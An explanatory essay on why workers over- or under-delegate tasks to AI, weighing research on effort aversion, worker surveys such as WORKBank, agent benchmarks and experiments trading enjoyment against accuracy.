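# How workers misjudge which tasks to delegate to AI

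## What good delegation requires and how it can fail

Delegation to AI means having an AI system do a task, or a distinct part of one, instead of doing it oneself. For example, an analyst might do the analysis but have a chatbot draft the report's summary, or a programmer might design the software but have a coding agent write the tests. Employers choose which systems to pay for, but workers often decide what to delegate, many times a day and without much thought.

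Those decisions are hard because AI does some tasks much better than others. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2026) starts from the fact that a system can answer one request correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to another that looks much the same. Researchers often call this uneven capability the "jagged frontier". A worker who can't tell which tasks AI does well may delegate too much or too little. Over-delegation is handing over a task when the expected harm from the AI's errors outweighs the savings. Under-use is keeping a task that the AI would do better or more cheaply, even after accounting for the effort of checking its work.

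Workers might make these errors because they delegate tasks they dislike, regardless of how well the AI does them. They might also misjudge what the AI can do. Either can lead to the same bad decision, so an observer who sees only which tasks a worker delegated cannot tell the cause.

### When a handover pays

Reliability is how often the AI's output on a given kind of task is good enough to use. It varies by task and by system, so a single score for a product can't measure it. Verification is checking the output for errors before using it. It takes time and usually misses some errors.

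With those terms the decision rule is short. A task is worth handing over when the time saved is worth more than the cost of prompting and checking plus the expected loss from errors that slip through. Write T for the value of the time saved, C for the cost of prompting and checking, r for reliability and L for the loss from a wrong result. If every error slips through, the handover pays when

T − C − (1 − r)L > 0.

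A hypothetical accountant regularly reconciles supplier invoices and writes a monthly commentary for a client. Each task takes $40 worth of her time. Delegating either to AI would cost $10 for prompting and checking, and a wrong result would cost the firm $200. The AI is 70% reliable on the invoices and 95% reliable on the commentary. Delegating the invoices brings an expected loss of 0.30 × $200 = $60, so the firm nets 40 − 10 − 60 = −$30. Delegating the commentary brings an expected loss of only $10, so the firm nets +$20. Delegation breaks even at 85% reliability, so the firm should want her to delegate only the commentary.

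Better checking reduces the firm's loss on the invoices less than one might hope, because the accountant still has to spend time doing the job herself when she catches an error. If her check caught half of the wrong reconciliations, the firm would still lose $6 on each handover. To break even, the check would have to catch five in eight and still cost $10. (How hard people check is a choice with its own costs.) The rule as written also assumes that the person never makes mistakes. If the accountant got one reconciliation in ten wrong, only the 20-point gap between her error rate and the AI's would count against delegating, and the firm's loss would shrink from $30 to $10.

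None of these calculations includes how the work feels to the person doing it, though a good deal of psychological research suggests that this matters too.

### What mental effort costs

Effort aversion is the tendency to avoid mental work because it is unpleasant, even when doing it would be worthwhile. For decades, psychologists assumed it existed, mostly by analogy with physical work, where animals and people reliably choose the easier of two routes to the same reward. Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010) could find no direct experimental test of whether people avoid mental effort, so they designed one in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*.

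In their "demand-selection" task, 43 people each drew 500 cards from two decks on a screen. Each card showed a number. If it was blue, the participant said whether it was less than five; if purple, whether it was even. The colour matched the previous card's 90% of the time in one deck but only 10% of the time in the other, so participants using the second deck had to keep switching between the two questions. Nobody told them about the difference. On average, they drew from the deck that required less switching 68% of the time, and 36 of the 43 (84%) preferred it.

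The design addresses several simpler explanations for this result. The experimenters told participants that the session would last an hour whatever they did, which removed the incentive to finish early. Fourteen people made more errors on the easy deck than on the hard one but still chose the easy deck 80% of the time, so fear of mistakes cannot fully explain the preference. Twelve people said they had noticed no difference between the decks, even after hearing what it was, and they chose the easy one 71% of the time. In a letter-matching task, two more rounds with numbers and a set of subtraction problems, people chose the easier option between 61% and 73% of the time. *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance* used a much larger sample of about 800 people, who chose the easier option 65% of the time. Those with higher IQ scores avoided the demanding option slightly more,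 which is evidence against the idea that people avoid a task only because they find it too hard.

A two-to-one preference shows that people avoid effort when they lose nothing by doing so, but not how much money they would give up to avoid it. *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?* (Westbrook, Kester and Braver, 2013) measured that amount with a method called effort discounting. Participants practised the N-back, a memory task in which letters appear one at a time and the person judges whether each matches the letter N places earlier. The 1-back is easy and the 4-back is hard. Participants then chose between repeating a hard level for $2.00 and repeating the 1-back for less, starting at $1.00. After each choice, the computer raised or lowered the offer for the 1-back, halving the size of the change each time, until it approached the amount at which the person had no preference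 between the two.

For the 25 younger adults, $2.00 for the harder 4-back task was worth the same as $0.98 for the easier 1-back. For the 25 older adults, aged 63 to 88, it was worth the same as $0.40. The younger group thus gave up about half their pay to avoid the harder task, and the older group gave up four fifths. Participants were paid for keeping up their effort, not for correct answers, and difficulty still had an effect when Westbrook and colleagues controlled for accuracy and response time. Individual choices varied very widely, with some people always taking the easy task and others always taking the hard one. The experiment also used small sums and short stretches of an artificial task, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to ordinary work. They do make it plausible that people can value avoiding mental effort at a sizeable fraction of the pay for it.

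*The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024) examined people's ratings of how tasks felt, which are more direct evidence of feelings than their choices are. It pooled 170 studies covering 358 tasks and 4,670 people, including surgeons, fighter pilots, amateur athletes and students. All the studies used the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate a task they have just done for effort, frustration and other qualities. Across tasks, each extra point of average effort was associated with 0.85 points more frustration (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.96). Of the fifteen characteristics of tasks and people tested, only geography altered this relationship, which was weaker in studies from Asia.

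That slope is steep, but average frustration was only 34.6 on a scale of 100, and most of these tasks were not miserable. David and colleagues also point out that no one manipulated effort to see how mood changed, so something else about the harder tasks could have produced both ratings. In *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*, Grund, Roelle and Schmid (2026) argue that the questionnaire's effort item measures how difficult a task is rather than how intensely a person thinks, and that the pooled studies may have included little or no thinking that people chose to do. Theories of intrinsic motivation predict that when people choose to think, more effort goes with less bad feeling. The objection seems strong against any claim that all thinking is unpleasant. It matters less for the parts of a job that an employer assigns, which resemble the tasks in the pooled studies fairly closely, and more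 for the parts that drew someone to the profession.

### Effort that people want to keep

People also seek out effort, for example by climbing mountains and playing chess. *The Effort Paradox* (Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola, 2018) collected evidence that effort adds value as well as being a burden. Buyers will pay more for furniture they assembled themselves than for the identical piece ready-made, a finding known as the IKEA effect. Students rewarded for hard problems later persist longer at unrelated ones. People who score high on need for cognition, a stable tendency to seek out and enjoy demanding thought, require less payment to take on mental work.

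The timing of this value matters a great deal for delegation. The IKEA effect arises after the work is done. An accountant may be proud of a commentary she has written, but that pride can keep her from handing over the next one only if she remembers it and expects to feel it again. Need for cognition and the absorbed state that psychologists call flow act before or during the work, so they are better candidates for explaining why someone would keep a task that AI does well. In an article from Radboud University, Erik Bijleveld, one of the three researchers behind the meta-analysis, accepts that generative AI can spare people irritating brainwork but predicts that they will find the results less rewarding afterwards because they took less effort. The meta-analysis did not test this prediction.

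Effort aversion has exceptions in the laboratory too. A quarter of the participants in *Modeling Dynamic Allocation of Effort in a Sequential Task Using Discounting Models* kept choosing the effortful option when it earned them no extra money. Some said they found the number-sorting interesting or did not want to sit waiting, and the task may have been too easy to be a burden. Participants in *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making* were fairly indifferent between two versions of a task that differed only modestly in difficulty, though individual preferences varied. According to a review by Otto et al. (2026), there is no settled explanation of why people are averse to effort in the first place.

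Inzlicht and colleagues note that people will seek out a harder task to escape the boredom of one that is too easy, and that sticking with a dull task can itself take effort. Someone may hate the invoices in the example because they are tedious rather than difficult. A worker's dislike of a task is therefore different from its mental difficulty, and an experiment on card decks measures only the difficulty. The experiments do show that people will give up money because of how mental work feels, though the amount varies enormously from person to person.

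### The accountant's own sum

Suppose the accountant dislikes reconciling invoices, and being spared that task is worth $50 to her. She enjoys writing the commentary, and that enjoyment is worth $30 to her. Suppose she also cares about the firm's money as if it were her own.

| | Invoices | Commentary |
|---|---|---|
| Value of time saved | +$40 | +$40 |
| Prompting and checking | −$10 | −$10 |
| Expected loss from AI errors | −$60 | −$10 |
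| **Firm's net from delegating** | **−$30** | **+$20** |
| Accountant's relief or lost enjoyment | +$50 | −$30 |
| **Accountant's total from delegating** | **+$20** | **−$10** |

She delegates the invoices and keeps the commentary, the reverse of what the firm would choose, because her feelings change the break-even points. She will delegate the invoices if the AI is more than 60% reliable, while the firm would require 85%. She would not gain by delegating the commentary even if the AI never made a mistake. Weaker feelings would also reverse the ranking, as long as the relief is worth more than $30 and the enjoyment more than $20.

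In the next case, the accountant has no preference between the two jobs, but she thinks the AI is 90% reliable on invoices when the true figure is 70%. She expects errors to cost 0.10 × $200 = $20 on average, leaving a net gain of $10, so she delegates the invoices. The firm loses $30, just as before. If she also thinks the AI is 80% reliable on the commentary when the true figure is 95%, she expects to lose $10 by delegating it, so she does it herself. She then makes the same choices as the accountant who acted on her feelings.

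### Over-delegation as a proposition

Gans gives the feelings version a formal treatment. He scales payoffs so that a flawless AI answer is worth 1 and doing without the AI is worth 0. Relying on the AI for a task x then yields

U(x) = 1 − σ²(x)/q,

where σ²(x) is the expected squared error of its answer on that task and q is larger when mistakes are cheap. The worker cannot see σ²(x) for the task in front of her. She has to go by the average, which gives an expected value of 1 − 1/R, with R standing for q divided by the average error that workers actually meet.

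The organisation wants delegation only when that expected value is at least zero, which means R ≥ 1. If doing the task herself takes effort that a worker counts as a private loss of c, she delegates whenever the expected value is at least −c, which means R ≥ 1/(1 + c). Between those thresholds, she delegates when the organisation would prefer that she didn't. With c = 0.5, this happens from R = 0.67 to R = 1. This result is Gans's Proposition 19. The accountant's invoices fit the same inequality because the firm's net of −$30 is below zero but above −$50.

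Uneven capability widens the gap, because firms tend to judge AI by benchmark averages. Gans illustrates this with a bridge that has one span of 2 metres and one of 8. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing spends four fifths of the way on the long one, so the average they experience is 6.8. In the same way, a benchmark that weights every region of tasks equally understates the error workers meet by a factor of 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the gaps in the AI's knowledge divided by their mean. If those gaps fall at random, the factor is 2. Measured on the benchmark's scale, the over-delegation range for c = 0.5 then runs from 1.33 to 2, twice as wide as it would be for an AI with evenly spaced gaps. A manager who trusts the benchmark sees a figure above 1 throughout that range and concludes that delegation is worthwhile. She would have no reason to stop the worker,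 and might well order everyone else to delegate too.

The proposition is theoretical, and Gans offers no data for it. It also includes only one effort cost and one decision about a random task, so it can explain why the worker delegates too much but not why she delegates the invoices and keeps the commentary. To explain that, c would have to vary by task and be negative for work she enjoys, a case Gans leaves out. He also assumes that the worker takes the organisation's losses fully into account, which many employees would not. If the accountant felt only a quarter of the $200, delegating the invoices would look $15 better to her than doing them, even if she didn't dislike the work and had no false beliefs.

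### Conflict of interest or mistake

The accountant who hands over the invoices she hates may be right to do so. Suppose she is self-employed and bears every cost herself. She gives up $30 in expected money for relief she values at $50, which is a good decision if dislike counts as a real cost, as economists ordinarily think it should.

As an employee she makes the same choice, but now the firm pays the $30 while she gets the $50. There is even a deal that would suit both. She could accept $40 less in pay for permission to delegate the invoices, and each side would come out $10 ahead. Hardly anyone writes contracts like that, so what remains is a conflict of interest over who bears the cost of her comfort. Better information will not resolve it, since she already knows that the AI is 70% reliable. Pay, rules or a redesigned job might. (If the $200 falls on the client, who had no part in the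 bargain, her relief does not settle the matter either.)

When the accountant delegates because of a false belief, the firm loses $30 and nobody gains $50. If she sees a record of the AI's past reconciliations and believes it, she will take the invoices back, even though her pay and preferences haven't changed. This is a true misjudgement, caused by poor calibration, which means that her predictions don't match what happens. Employers who mistake a conflict of interest for ignorance will run training courses that change nothing, and those who make the opposite mistake will police people who only needed the figures.

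Workers who delegate a task because they dislike it may well also misjudge how much time AI will save them, because dislike can bias a forecast. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, found that people who agreed more strongly with statements such as "thinking is not my idea of fun" predicted larger time savings from AI. The evidence is thin, because it rests on two questionnaire items that each barely reached statistical significance. If the finding holds up, some people who seem to give up money to avoid work they dislike are also wrong about how much it costs them.

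### What a proper test would measure

To find out whether workers delegate what they dislike instead of what AI does reliably, a study needs three measurements on the same tasks: how much the worker dislikes each one, how reliable the AI is on it, and whether the worker delegates it. Any two of these can mislead without the third. Suppose a survey finds that people delegate the work they hate. If AI happens to be good at that work, they are doing what their employers would want. In the accountant's case, swapping the two reliability figures would be enough to produce this result. Suppose instead that usage records show people delegating tasks on which AI often fails. Without a measure of dislike, researchers can only guess that effort aversion is the reason. With all three measurements, they can compare tasks on which the AI is equally reliable and see whether workers still delegate the disliked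 ones more often. Also measuring the worker's own estimate of the AI's reliability would then show whether a poor choice came from a conflict of interest or from a mistake about what the AI does reliably.

Yu and colleagues studied 1,237 American adults using 24 short tasks, such as naming Olympic medallists or editing a text. One group of 401 read the tasks, predicted how long each would take with and without help, and said whether they would use the help, which came from AI for some and from another person for others. A separate group of 836 did the tasks, either alone or with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and rated the effort afterwards. Working with the AI lowered rated effort by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale but saved no time overall. The first group had expected it to save time (a "speedup illusion"). A person could therefore sensibly delegate such a task just to reduce the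 effort.

But the choices were hypothetical, and the people who stated them were not the ones who felt the effort. Effort ratings also don't measure dislike, since a boring task can be unpleasant without being hard. The researchers graded the answers to discard bad ones, which removed 6.3% of those from people working alone and 4.0% of those from people with AI. They did not compare the AI's success rate on each task with people's willingness to delegate it.

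## Which tasks workers say they want AI to take

A Stanford survey comes closer to the comparison that Yu and colleagues left out. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations which of their tasks they wanted AI to take over, and asked 52 AI experts which of those tasks AI could handle. Their database, WORKBank, covers 844 tasks, with data from January to May 2025.

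The tasks came from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people in each occupation do. The researchers kept tasks that people can do on a computer and do at least monthly, and workers rated only those they had done themselves. Before rating anything, workers talked through their jobs, including how they imagined using AI. For each task, they then rated how worried they would be about losing their job if AI could do it, and how much they enjoyed it, leaving salary aside. After these ratings, they answered a question that began, "If an AI system can do this task for you completely ..." Answers ran from 1 (not at all) through 3 (moderately) to 5 (entirely).

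### The most and least wanted handovers

For 46.1% of tasks, the average answer was above 3, which Shao and colleagues count as a positive attitude. Strong feelings were rarer, with 7.1% of tasks averaging 4 or more and 6.2% averaging 2 or less. Every tax preparer who rated scheduling appointments with clients gave it a 5. Emergency dispatchers averaged 4.67 for maintaining rosters and call-out files, and payroll clerks averaged 4.60 for correcting past errors in pay.

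At the low end, editors wanted to keep writing stories (1.60) and graphic designers wanted to keep creating layouts (1.78). Some of the low ratings would surprise an outsider. Librarians gave only 1.67 to having AI catalogue their collections, and accountants gave 1.75 to having it prepare and examine accounting records, so an accountant who hates reconciling invoices may not be typical. Preferences also varied a lot within a single job. Logistics analysts gave 4.33 to having AI analyze logistics operations but 1.50 to having it contact vendors about materials.

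When workers answered 3 or more, the researchers asked why and let them tick several reasons from a list. The most common reason was freeing up time for higher-value work, ticked in 69.4% of responses. Workers called the task "repetitive or tedious" in 46.6% of responses and "stressful or mentally draining" in 25.5%. They expected AI to improve the quality of their work in 46.6% as well. Tedium and stress are forms of dislike, while quality is the reason closest to reliability. The most common reason fits either, since someone can want time for better work without disliking the task.

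### Desire set against capability

At least two experts rated how far existing AI systems could automate each task. Shao and colleagues combined these ratings with workers' desire for automation to sort the tasks into four zones.

| | Experts rate AI's capability high | Experts rate AI's capability low |
|---|---|---|
| **Workers' desire high** | "Green light", 43% of tasks: scheduling appointments with tax clients | "R&D opportunity", 13%: creating production schedules |
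| **Workers' desire low** | "Red light", 32%: contacting vendors about materials | "Low priority", 13%: tracing lost baggage |

The production schedules come from Stanford HAI's *What Workers Really Want from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the university's summary of the study. The examples in the bottom row combine two sources. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a technology blogger, lists the occupations (logistics analysts and ticket agents) for those zones, and the tasks come from the paper's list of tasks workers least want to hand over.

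Based on the sizes of the zones, workers only slightly favored the tasks AI could handle. Their desire to hand over a task was high for 58% of the tasks that experts rated AI capable of, and for 50% of the rest. If workers delegated every task they wanted to, 77% of those tasks would be within AI's rated ability, compared with 75% of all tasks.

Shao and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are reversed. Across tasks, workers' desire for AI to take a task had a correlation of 0.17 with experts' ratings of AI's capability, −0.28 with enjoyment of the task and −0.22 with worry about losing one's job. Desire was somewhat more strongly correlated with enjoyment than with the experts' ratings, but neither predicted it well.

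AI being better at the tasks people enjoy less could explain only a little of why workers want to hand those tasks over. Even if enjoyment and AI capability had a correlation of −0.5, the link between enjoyment and desire for automation would shrink only from −0.28 to about −0.23 among tasks AI does equally well. WORKBank therefore supports the idea that workers want to shed tasks they dislike whether or not AI does them well.

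### How far the ratings can be trusted

Workers had to suppose that the AI could already do the whole task. Anyone who took this literally had no reason to think about reliability, so even well-informed workers might give ratings that correlate only weakly with capability. The accountant could want AI to take her invoices if it were able to, and still refuse to hand them over today. The desire ratings are closer to a measure of the relief or lost enjoyment she would expect than of whether she would delegate the task.

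Some workers probably had doubts about AI in mind anyway. In the spoken interviews, 28.0% expressed fears or other negative feelings about using it, and 45.0% of that group mentioned its accuracy, capability or reliability. That is about one participant in eight. (Stanford HAI reports the 45% as if it applied to everyone surveyed.)

The comparison between enjoyment and capability is also uneven, because the same person rated enjoyment and desire within a minute or so and may have tried to be consistent, while strangers rated capability. Once Shao and colleagues had accounted for workers' backgrounds and attitudes, only 5% of the remaining variation in desire lay between tasks, and the rest came from workers who disagreed about the same task. With no more than about eight ratings per task on average, most of the difference between tasks' scores reflects who happened to answer. This noise pulls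 correlations towards zero, and the usual correction would raise the figure for capability from 0.17 to about 0.3. Its effect on the figure for enjoyment is less clear, because one person's quirks can affect both of her ratings. The data are therefore weak evidence that enjoyment matters more than capability, but fairly good evidence that capability is a poor guide to what workers want.

The experts did not agree closely either. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.54, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Nearly half of the experts were PhD students. The experts gave opinions about what AI could do without running it on the tasks, so their opinions are only a rough stand-in for its reliability.

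Workers also rated human involvement on a five-level scale, from an AI working alone to one that needs a person continuously. Equal partnership was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. Workers chose more human involvement than the experts did on 47.5% of tasks, and the gap was two levels on 16.4% of tasks, according to the project's website, Stanford SALT Lab's *Future of Work with AI Agents*. Shao and colleagues call this the level that workers desire, but they asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", so the answers may show that workers think less of AI's abilities than the experts do. If the experts are right, that belief could lead even people with no attachment to the work to under-use AI.

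### From wishes to use

Shao and colleagues also compared workers' wishes with Anthropic's records of how people used its chatbot, Claude.ai, in December 2024 and January 2025. The ten occupations whose workers had the highest average desire for AI to take on their tasks accounted for only 1.26% of that use. The researchers suggest that early adopters and certain kinds of job dominate the records, so usage lags behind what workers need.

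The gap between the tasks workers want AI to take and the tasks they use it for may have more mundane explanations. The percentage isn't adjusted for how many people work in each occupation, so a small occupation will have a small share however keen its members are. Many of the tasks workers most want to hand over also require access to an employer's systems. For example, a chatbot can't book an appointment in a calendar it can't access, even if it can draft a message proposing one. And because the comparison is between occupations, it could miss a programmer who uses Claude mostly for the parts of her own job that she dislikes. The gap is real, but it could come from failures of AI, employers' rules or workers who never thought to try.

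### Newer tests of the wanted tasks

The expert ratings are now well out of date. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on work that people in WORKBank wanted to delegate. Its 130 tasks were built from the duties workers wanted to hand over in 35 occupations where the average desire to delegate was above 3. Each task came with a folder of files, some of which contradicted each other. Reporters most wanted to hand over fact-checking, so one of their tasks was to check several years of water-quality data against federal guidance.

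An AI grader gave credit for a chain of reasoning only if every step was correct. On the harder half of the tasks, the best of 36 combinations of model and software was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code, which earned 45.9% of the available credit. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025 as the WORKBank survey ended, earned 21.9% in the same software. Performance on these tasks more than doubled within about a year, so some tasks in the "R&D opportunity" zone have probably moved into the green zone.

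An output could earn half the credit and still contain an error that ruins it, so the 45.9% score is not the share of outputs that were good enough to use. Li and colleagues contrast their results with GDPval, a benchmark of economically valuable tasks on which leading models score above 70. But JobBench has messier files and stricter marking, so the contrast does not show that AI is worse at the work people want to give away. Finding out would require running the same kind of test on tasks workers want to keep, which JobBench leaves out.

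### Pleasant tasks and pointless ones

Workers who keep enjoyable tasks for themselves would lose the most if AI were best at those tasks. Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, asked 202 workers to rate 171 tasks from their own occupations on 33 statements about what makes work meaningful. They then had GPT-4o rate 10,131 tasks in the role of workers. They used a patent-based index to decide which tasks were exposed to AI, meaning that AI could plausibly do them or speed them up substantially.

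The exposed tasks scored higher on creativity, happiness and freedom to decide how to do the work. The less exposed ones involved more emotional awareness, face-to-face contact and relationships. When Ranjit and colleagues repeated the analysis with the human ratings alone, six of the seven differences held up, including the one for happiness, but the one for creativity did not. The finding that creative tasks are more exposed therefore depends on a language model's guesses about how workers see their tasks. Patents are also evidence of what inventors are trying to build, so an AI system may still be unreliable at a task that many patents describe.

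In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) used 620 ratings from the same workers to study tasks that feel pointless. They built a five-item scale from anthropologist David Graeber's theory of "bullshit jobs", with statements such as "The task feels pointless". An increase of one standard deviation on this scale was associated with a 0.39-point stronger desire for AI to take the task, on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.48). The statistical model included a separate term for each task, so the estimate largely compares workers who rated the same task. This comparison helps separate dislike of a task from AI's reliability as reasons to delegate. Two loan officers may disagree about whether processing applications is pointless, but the AI available to them is much the same, so its reliability can't easily explain why one is keener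 to delegate.

Workers also thought that the tasks they found pointless needed less human involvement, by 0.22 points per standard deviation. Ghia and colleagues take this as a sign that such tasks are feasible to automate as well as unwanted, but acknowledge that they measured only perceived feasibility. Another possible explanation is that people assume a task they don't care about is easy to get right. The tasks with high pointlessness scores included drafting and reviewing legal documents, where a mistake can be expensive. For pointless tasks, workers also preferred an AI that was fast and simple, and cared less about precision and explanations. If they act on these preferences, they will delegate too much of the work they are least inclined to check for errors.

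### Trust at work and at home

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Each participant saw nine of 45 scenarios, which covered nine areas of life including paid work, and said how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. On a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount), travel averaged 2.40 and communication 2.37. Workplace tasks averaged 1.96, close to "a moderate amount", and mental health and emotional support had the lowest average, 1.51.

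Trust in the AI was the strongest predictor of these preferences. Each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with 0.47 points more desired automation, after adjusting for the area of life, the person's background and their other views about the task. Each extra point of worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling was associated with 0.08 points less. People's answers reflected their trust and this worry even though the question, like WORKBank's, told them to assume the AI could do the task completely.

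This seems to conflict with WORKBank, where desire was linked more strongly to enjoyment than to capability. But Wheeler and colleagues measured people's own beliefs about the AI, while Shao and colleagues used experts' opinions. Both results would follow if people delegate based on how reliable they think AI is and are often wrong. Misjudging AI's reliability would then be a larger part of the problem than the WORKBank correlations alone suggest.

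However, the comparison of trust and fulfilment with dislike is unfair, because fear of a duller life is a much bigger worry than not wanting to fill in an expenses form. Wheeler and colleagues asked people who had done each task how they felt about doing it, from very negative to very positive, but left that rating out of the main model. The scenarios were also hypothetical, and people may report trusting an AI with a task partly because they want it to do the task.

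People who wanted at least some help from AI also described how it should do the task. Of the 2,156 usable answers, 48.0% included a request for AI to carry out the task or produce the finished result, and 66.2% included a request for it to assist or work alongside the person. Many included both. Only 8.8% explicitly mentioned wanting to review, approve or override what AI did.

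## How people weigh enjoyment against accuracy when assigning tasks

In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy people would give up to avoid unpleasant work. They told people how accurate the AI would be and then asked them to choose. WORKBank and similar surveys could not measure this tradeoff because they asked people to imagine that AI could do a whole task.

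### The managers' choice

Participants played a manager assigning a series of "special projects", each to either an employee or an AI system. An employee who got a project would do it instead of their usual work. Participants saw two numbers for each project. The first was the employee's expected accuracy minus the AI's. Accuracy here is close to reliability, and ranged from 0 (the employee or AI would definitely not do the project well) to 100 (they would definitely do it as well as possible). The second number was how much the employee would enjoy the project compared with their usual work, from −100 (much less) to 100 (much more).

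The 315 projects combined every enjoyment level in steps of 10 with every accuracy difference from −35 to 35 in steps of 5. Participants did not know what any project involved, so they could not rely on views about which kinds of work belong to humans. They were also told to assume that the employee and the AI would take equally long, and that the accuracy figure already included any effect of enjoyment on effort. Without the second assumption, a manager might give an employee pleasant work because the employee would do it better.

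In the first experiment, 200 Americans recruited through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, each assigned 63 projects. In the second, 600 other people did the same with projects labelled as low, medium or high stakes for the organisation. Collins and colleagues preregistered both experiments, recording their predictions and main analyses in advance. They also screened strictly for bots and inattention, which excluded about three in ten recruits. Those who remained may have weighed the two numbers more carefully than a busy manager would.

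### The exchange rate

Collins and colleagues fitted a logistic model to the choices:

Pr(employee gets the project) = σ(β₀ + β₁Δ + β₂ρ).

Here Δ is the accuracy difference and ρ is the employee's enjoyment. The function σ turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The intercept β₀ captures any general preference for the employee or the AI, such as a wish to leave employees to their usual work. The weights β₁ and β₂ were 0.09 and 0.03, both clearly above zero, so people considered both accuracy and enjoyment.

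Dividing β₁ by β₂ gives the exchange rate, the number of enjoyment points needed to offset one point of accuracy. It was 3.46 (95% confidence interval 3.11 to 3.87; the rounded weights above would give 3). If the employee were 10 points more accurate than the AI, people would be evenly split, leaving the intercept aside, when the project was about 35 points less enjoyable than the employee's usual work. If it were less enjoyable than that, most would give it to the AI despite its lower accuracy.

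The rate was 3.01 for projects the employee would enjoy less than their usual work and 4.05 for those they would enjoy more. A lower rate means enjoyment counts for more, so 40 points of dislike offset about 13 accuracy points, while 40 points of extra enjoyment offset about 10. People were more willing to spare an employee a bad project than to let them have a good one. Collins and colleagues see a parallel with loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, although here the loss would fall on someone else.

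If workers make similar trade-offs, disliking a task will cause more over-delegation than liking a task just as strongly will cause under-use. Over-delegation may still not be more common overall. Ranjit and colleagues found that the tasks most exposed to AI tend to be happier ones, so enjoyment and accuracy may conflict more often over pleasant work.

The model pools everyone's choices, so 3.46 may not describe any particular person. Some participants may have looked only at accuracy while others cared mostly about the employee.

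### Raising the stakes

People gave accuracy more weight when the stakes were higher. The table shows the exchange rates between enjoyment and accuracy from the second experiment and applies them to a project that is 40 points less enjoyable than the employee's usual work. The last two columns exclude the intercept.

| Stakes | Exchange rate (95% confidence interval) | Accuracy points offset by the dislike | Share choosing the employee if they are 10 points more accurate |
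|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.96 (2.77 to 3.16) | 13.5 | 43% |
| Medium | 4.03 (3.78 to 4.30) | 9.9 | 50% |
| High | 6.11 (5.66 to 6.61) | 6.5 | 59% |

An employee with a 10-point advantage would therefore usually be spared the project when stakes are low and assigned it when they are high. The shares are calculated from the fitted weights, not counted from people's answers. The change is gradual, since moving from low to high stakes would alter the choice of only about one person in six.

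When stakes rose from low to medium, people put more weight on accuracy, while the weight on enjoyment hardly changed (0.027 to 0.026). From medium to high stakes, the weight on enjoyment fell to 0.018 and the weight on accuracy rose only slightly. The exchange rates for liked and disliked projects did not clearly differ at low stakes, but at high stakes the rate was 2.37 points higher for liked projects. As stakes rose, the wish to spare people unpleasant work therefore weakened less than the wish to give them pleasant work. The table thus somewhat understates how much accuracy people would give up for a disliked project at medium or high stakes.

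Protecting accuracy when errors are expensive seems sensible, but participants may not have protected it enough. In the earlier example, the accountant's $50 of relief offset 25 points of reliability when an error cost $200. If an error cost $400, the same relief would offset only 12.5 points. For anyone who puts a fixed dollar value on relief, the amount of relief needed to offset each point of reliability should rise in proportion to the cost of an error.

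To spare someone the same amount of dislike, participants would give up 13.5 points of accuracy on projects described as "not very important" and about half that, 6.5 points, on projects described as "very important". Suppose an error costs the organisation $200 on the first kind of project and $2,000 on the second. The lost accuracy would then cost it $27 on average at low stakes and $130 at high stakes. Participants saw no dollar figures and may have imagined a smaller difference. Still, if people respond this weakly to stakes at work, the most expensive over-delegation will be on important tasks, even though they give up fewer points of accuracy there.

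### A preference for humans

High stakes can also make people favour a human regardless of enjoyment. The exchange rate doesn't capture this preference because it is part of the intercept. In *When it really matters*, Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2024) asked 150 German students to choose whether an imaginary company should follow a management consultant, who was right in 60% of cases, or a computer program, which was right in 70%. The students earned €1 if the decision succeeded, so choosing the consultant cost them 10 cents on average. The share who chose the consultant was 17% when the decision hardly mattered to the company and 31% when it could threaten the company's survival.

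That difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056), though it was larger and clearer among the 99 business students. Respondents to the survey by Wheeler and colleagues also showed a general preference for people, rating their trust in human workers at 3.41 on a five-point scale and their trust in AI agents at 3.02. People may therefore assign an important task to a human even when AI does it better and nobody enjoys it.

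### Language models as managers

Managers may ask AI for advice on such decisions, so Collins and colleagues gave the same choices to 21 language models. Most also traded accuracy for enjoyment, but how much they traded varied widely, even within a model family. When the stakes were unspecified, 13 models had exchange rates that differed significantly from people's, and eight of those gave enjoyment less weight than people did. Six models weighed enjoyment more heavily when the employee would like the project than when they would dislike it, the opposite of what people did. Nearly all the models reacted more strongly to stakes than people did. The median rise in the exchange rate from low to high stakes was 18.1, compared with 3.2 for people, and at high stakes five models always chose the more accurate worker when accuracy and enjoyment conflicted. So a manager could get quite different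 advice depending on which model she asked and how important she said the project was.

### Generosity at no cost

The human participants earned $12 an hour whatever they chose, and no real employee had to do a project. They therefore lost no money by considering the employee's enjoyment, which may have made them more generous than they would be at work. In *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* (2026), people decided how to split a sum of money with someone else. They were more selfish with real money than with hypothetical money when the sum was £5, but there was no significant difference when it was £1. If Collins and colleagues had docked participants' pay for errors, enjoyment would probably have counted for less and the exchange rate would have been higher.

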